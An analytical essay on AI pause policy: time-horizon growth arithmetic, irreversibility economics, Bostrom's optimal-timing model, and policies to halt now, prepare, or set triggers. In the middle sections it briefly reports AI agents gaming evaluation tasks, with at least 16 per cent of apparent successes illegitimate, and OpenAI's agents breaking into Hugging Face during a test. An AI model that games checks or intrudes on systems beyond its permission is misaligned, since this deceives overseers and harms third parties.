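António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a meeting in Geneva on 6 July 2026 that AI was advancing at "runaway speed". "The door is still open," he said. "But it will not stay open long." According to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he asked for common methods of testing frontier systems, a pledge to protect children, money for poorer countries and a ban on weapons that kill without human control, but he did not ask for a halt.

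On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to US Senate leaders that the summer's AI incidents and whistleblower accounts "demand a strong response". In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups ask for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

A week later, the campaigner Andrea Miotti went much further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

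All three appeals say that time is short, but their requests range from a child-safety pledge to a prohibition. A deadline is a reason to act soon, but it doesn't determine what to do. The deadline may also be political rather than technical. In July, Axios used the phrase "historic tipping point" to describe growing support for a way to slow AI down, and such support can fade even if the technology doesn't advance.

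In September 2025, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. A few weeks before that deadline, the United States and China had got no further than a dialogue and a channel for handling incidents. If the deadline passes without disaster, some people will trust the next one less. But the lack of a disaster would be poor evidence that the deadline was wrong, because a point of no return can come years before any harm.

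That delay is the main reason for acting on incomplete evidence. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, titled his essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026).

### How much AI can improve before a halt takes effect

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every T months, and stopping takes L months. If development continues at the same pace until the halt, the measure grows in the meantime by a factor of

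2^(L/T)

The exponent is the number of doublings during the stopping time, L. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, so 18 months is a reasonable value for L. If the measure doubles every 7 months, it grows about 6 times before the halt. If it doubles every 105 days, it grows about 37 times. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so the result depends heavily on the estimated pace.

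Both doubling times come from METR's work on time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, not the time the AI takes. To estimate the horizon, METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

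METR has revised its estimate of the doubling time, which it first put at about 7 months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* used more tasks and put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. By October the figure since 2023 was about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 105-day figure comes from a blog post, *METR Time Horizons*, and is the midpoint of two recent trends, three and four months. METR does not use it as its headline figure.

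| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original estimate, 2019–2025 | 6 times |
| 129 days (range 104–158) | METR's trend since 2023, as of October 2026 | 19 times (11–38) |
| 105 days | The blog post's midpoint | 37 times |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, as of January 2026 | About 70 times |

The best current figure is therefore about 19 times, roughly halfway between 6 and 37 when counted in doublings. It may already be out of date. The blogger expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, whereas METR's later work at Anthropic found an acceleration, though on a different measure. Time horizons can no longer show whether growth has slowed or accelerated, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR has not measured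 most of the newer models.

None of these factors measures danger. A 19-fold increase in time horizon means that an AI can do tasks that would take a person 19 times as long. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew about 90-fold, from under four minutes to more than five hours, but AI did not become 90 times as dangerous. A much smaller increase could be disastrous if it let a model complete the last step in designing a biological weapon.

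The tasks are also well specified, unlike much real work, and METR compares the AI with a newcomer to the job rather than an experienced employee. Even on these tasks, AI agents sometimes cheat. Metavert reports that a review of runs on the longest tasks found that at least 16 per cent of apparent successes were illegitimate.

The choice of measure also makes a large difference. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested how well models answer questions without writing out their reasoning. The time horizon measured this way is roughly three minutes and has doubled only about once a year. At that rate, it would grow less than threefold in 18 months.

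The formula is more useful for comparing stopping times than for predicting danger. At 129 days per doubling, time horizons would grow about 360 times during the three years a treaty might take. If governments prepared well enough to stop within three months, they would grow only about 1.6 times. Stopping sooner is less risky, even if nobody knows what a given time horizon means for safety.

### Keeping an option open

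Economists have a general argument for caution when a decision is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, and Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in the same year. They showed that a choice that can't be undone has a drawback that is easy to overlook, because it removes the chance to use whatever people learn later.

Say a dam would be worth 10. The valley it would flood is worth either 0 or 16 as a nature reserve, with equal chances, and a study will show which within a year. On average the reserve is worth 8, so building the dam seems better than keeping the valley. If the government waits for the study, a year's lost electricity reduces the dam's value to 9. Half the time the government then builds the dam and gets 9, and half the time it keeps the valley and gets 16. The average is 12.5, so waiting is worth 2.5 more than building at once.

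In this example, waiting means not building, but people who want to "wait and see" in AI policy usually mean that companies should keep building while governments watch. If the next model could do irreversible harm, Arrow and Fisher's argument supports delaying the irreversible step rather than continuing to build. That step might be training the model or publishing its weights.

Regulation can also be irreversible. A company that abandons a half-built data centre won't get its money back if the danger turns out to be imaginary. An agency that has gained the power to inspect computers may never give it up. In 2000 the economist Robert Pindyck described the same conflict in environmental policy, where the sunk costs of a rule are a reason to wait and lasting damage is a reason to act early. Economic theory alone can't determine which matters more. A six-month stop to the largest training runs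 would have fairly small sunk costs, whereas a permanent ban could write off hundreds of billions of dollars.

Waiting also helps only if people learn something in time to use it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought they usually learn too late. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, he argued that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Winter and Bullock describe a version of it for AI, in which governments that act early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, and those that act late may have missed their chance.

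Collingridge advised governments to keep technologies flexible and prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than ban whatever they can't predict. For AI, that would favour hosted models over open weights. It would also favour hospitals that can still work without AI and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

### A worked comparison

Some invented numbers show how these considerations combine. Suppose that stopping now costs 1 and is certain to prevent a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. If nobody stops AI now or later, the chance of the catastrophe is 5 per cent. There is a 0.5 chance that a warning comes in time, and a 0.5 chance that stopping still works by then. Waiting therefore prevents the catastrophe only a quarter of the time, and its expected cost is

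0.05 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 37.5

The cost of the later halt would add less than 0.03. On these numbers, waiting is about 37 times as expensive as stopping now. A sceptic might put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and both of the other chances at 0.9:

0.001 × 1,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

The loss from waiting is now about a fifth of the loss from stopping. The two results differ by a factor of almost 200. The disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is accounts for a factor of 50, and the disagreement about warnings and brakes accounts for only a factor of 4.

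The same arithmetic puts a price on better brakes. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, raising the chance that stopping still works from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth:

| Chance that a warning comes in time | Cost of waiting if stopping works half the time | Cost of waiting if it works 90% of the time | Value of the better brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 10 |
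| 0.9 | 27.5 | 9.5 | 18 |

Brakes are worth much more to people who will know when to use them, so spending on model evaluation and spending on chip tracking each make the other more valuable. Even with the sceptic's estimate of 0.1 per cent and a 0.9 chance of a warning, the better brakes are worth 0.36, or about a third of the cost of a halt.

The comparison favours an early halt by assuming that it is sure to work. If a halt prevented the catastrophe only half the time, the expected loss would be 26 (1 from the halt and 25 from the remaining risk), which is still less than the 37.5 from waiting. Waiting would be better if the halt's chance of success were below about 27 per cent. The result depends just as much on the assumption that halting causes a loss of only 1. If that loss were 40, waiting would be better even with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

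The model also leaves out false alarms. If the sceptic expects a 50 per cent chance of halting needlessly at some point, the expected loss from waiting is 0.69 instead of 0.19. The two chances may also be linked, since a frightening incident would make politicians more willing to stop, but a very late one might leave them without the means to do so. And the model includes only one decision, although governments can halt for six months, learn something and decide again.

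### The case against stopping early

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience, thinks many people underestimate the harm of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation and will certainly die without it, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

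His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

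Few people want to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer but costs the lives of those who die in the meantime. His formula gives these results:

| Safety work cuts the risk each year by | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
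| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate speed. Waiting achieves little if safety research barely reduces the risk, and a short delay is enough if research reduces it very quickly. In the 10 per cent row, the launch goes ahead with a risk of nearly 19 per cent.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them, so a month's pause then would achieve more than a month's pause today. He advises moving quickly towards the capability, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions of the model, it is even best to speed up at first.

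Bostrom leaves out future generations, which greatly changes the answer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) looks at humanity's survival instead. By that standard, waiting another year is worthwhile if the safety work done in that year reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk that something else ends humanity in the meantime. Suppose other threats have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. If AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth annually, the best delay is almost 30 years. Bostrom's model recommends eight months on the same assumptions about AI. In online comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that leaving out future generations was such a decisive assumption that the paper should have put it up front. Another replied that governments normally care little about people who might live thousands of years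 from now, or even about people in other countries.

Bostrom also assumes in his models that the danger comes when somebody launches the system, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a model can do harm while researchers are studying it, the best time for safety research is also dangerous. The final pause requires a lead over competitors, and Bostrom acknowledges that any lead is now a few months. A developer that builds the system quickly may have no time for that pause unless its rivals have agreed to wait.

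His objections to badly designed pauses don't depend on how he values future people. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to support a later one. Work may move to less careful developers or, if the law exempts national security, to the armed forces. A pause can also become a permanent ban that nobody intended.

Progress may also jump suddenly when a pause ends. Suppose developers stop large training runs for two years while the supply of compute triples each year and better methods cut the compute they need by two-thirds each year. The first training run afterwards could be equivalent to one 81 times as large as before (9 × 9). People would face several years' progress at once, without the chance to get used to the models in between. This is a good argument for including chips and research in a long pause, as Scher and colleagues propose. It is a weaker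 argument against a pause of a few months, because at the same rates three months would lead to a jump of only about 1.7 times.

Other critics fear that progress would never resume after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI depends on a wave of investment that would collapse during a pause and be hard to restart. If so, AI progress is much easier to stop than Krueger fears. A short halt would also be more expensive, and a long one easier to enforce.

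Economists who study regulation under uncertainty tend to recommend something between halting a technology and leaving it unregulated. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's risks over time. In the model, the best course is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption, contrary to the common view that a more promising technology should be rolled out faster.

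Their model covers the use of a technology, but a company can develop a dangerous AI system that nobody else uses. Also, if regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, slower adoption delays those discoveries. This favours early use of products that a company can withdraw, but it doesn't support releasing model weights, which the company can't withdraw.

### Three policies

Besides halting AI development now or letting it continue, governments could prepare the means to halt it later or commit to halting it if a specific event occurs.

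Miotti and Krueger want to act now, as do Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, whose bill to pause advanced AI development also has supporters inside the industry. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". A halt now would not depend on a warning or a forecast, but it would have to rely on the inspectors and agreements that exist today, and there are hardly any.

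The 1,200 or so AI company employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter chose preparation. They write that society may need "the option to buy time" (the letter is reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed rules that the United States could adopt on its own to control when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Barnett's suggestions for tracking chips are also a form of preparation.

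Preparation has dangers too. Politicians may treat it as a substitute for a decision, and companies can sign a letter supporting future limits on AI while they speed up its development. The monitoring that preparation requires could also continue after the reason for it is gone.

The third policy is to agree in advance on what would justify a halt. An early version, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposes that developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, of whom 93 per cent agreed that companies should stop if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. It is easy to agree on this while "sufficiently" is undefined. Setting the threshold in advance is useful because people argue about the definition before a particular company's product is at stake.

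The earlier model can compare the three, if preparation costs 0.1 and raises the chance that stopping works to 0.9, and an agreed trigger raises the chance of a timely warning to 0.9 as well:

| Policy | Expected cost if a catastrophe is 5% likely | Expected cost if it is 0.1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 1 | 1 |
| Carry on without preparing | 37.5 | 0.75 |
| Prepare the means to halt | 27.6 | 0.65 |
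| Prepare and commit to a trigger | 9.6 | 0.29 |

Preparing has a better result than carrying on in both columns, so people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 50 could still support it, though they would still disagree about a halt. On these numbers, halting now is the best policy for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about 0.5 per cent. If the loss from a halt were 20 instead of 1, that threshold would be above 10 per cent. Much of the argument between campaigners and people like Bostrom is therefore about how much would be lost by halting, as well as how dangerous AI is.

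A trigger for stopping AI progress has to come early enough to allow for the time stopping takes. Suppose danger began when AI could do tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every 129 days and stopping took 18 months, governments would have to act when AI could do tasks of about 8½ hours, a level it passed in early 2026. If preparation cut the stopping time to three months, they could wait until AI could do 98-hour tasks. But METR can't reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours, so the later trigger would need a test that does not yet exist.

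A trigger also needs someone to enforce it. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when keeping it began to look likely to put the company at a disadvantage, and OpenAI judged for itself whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. A law would be harder to abandon, though legislators can change their minds too. If Irving is right that the decisive evidence will come too late, even an enforceable trigger may never go off.

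Governments could avoid this problem by reversing the trigger, so that large training runs stop on an agreed date unless developers produce safety cases of the kind OpenAI has proposed. Opponents of an early halt could fairly object that, as long as nobody knows how to write a convincing safety case, this rule would only postpone the halt.
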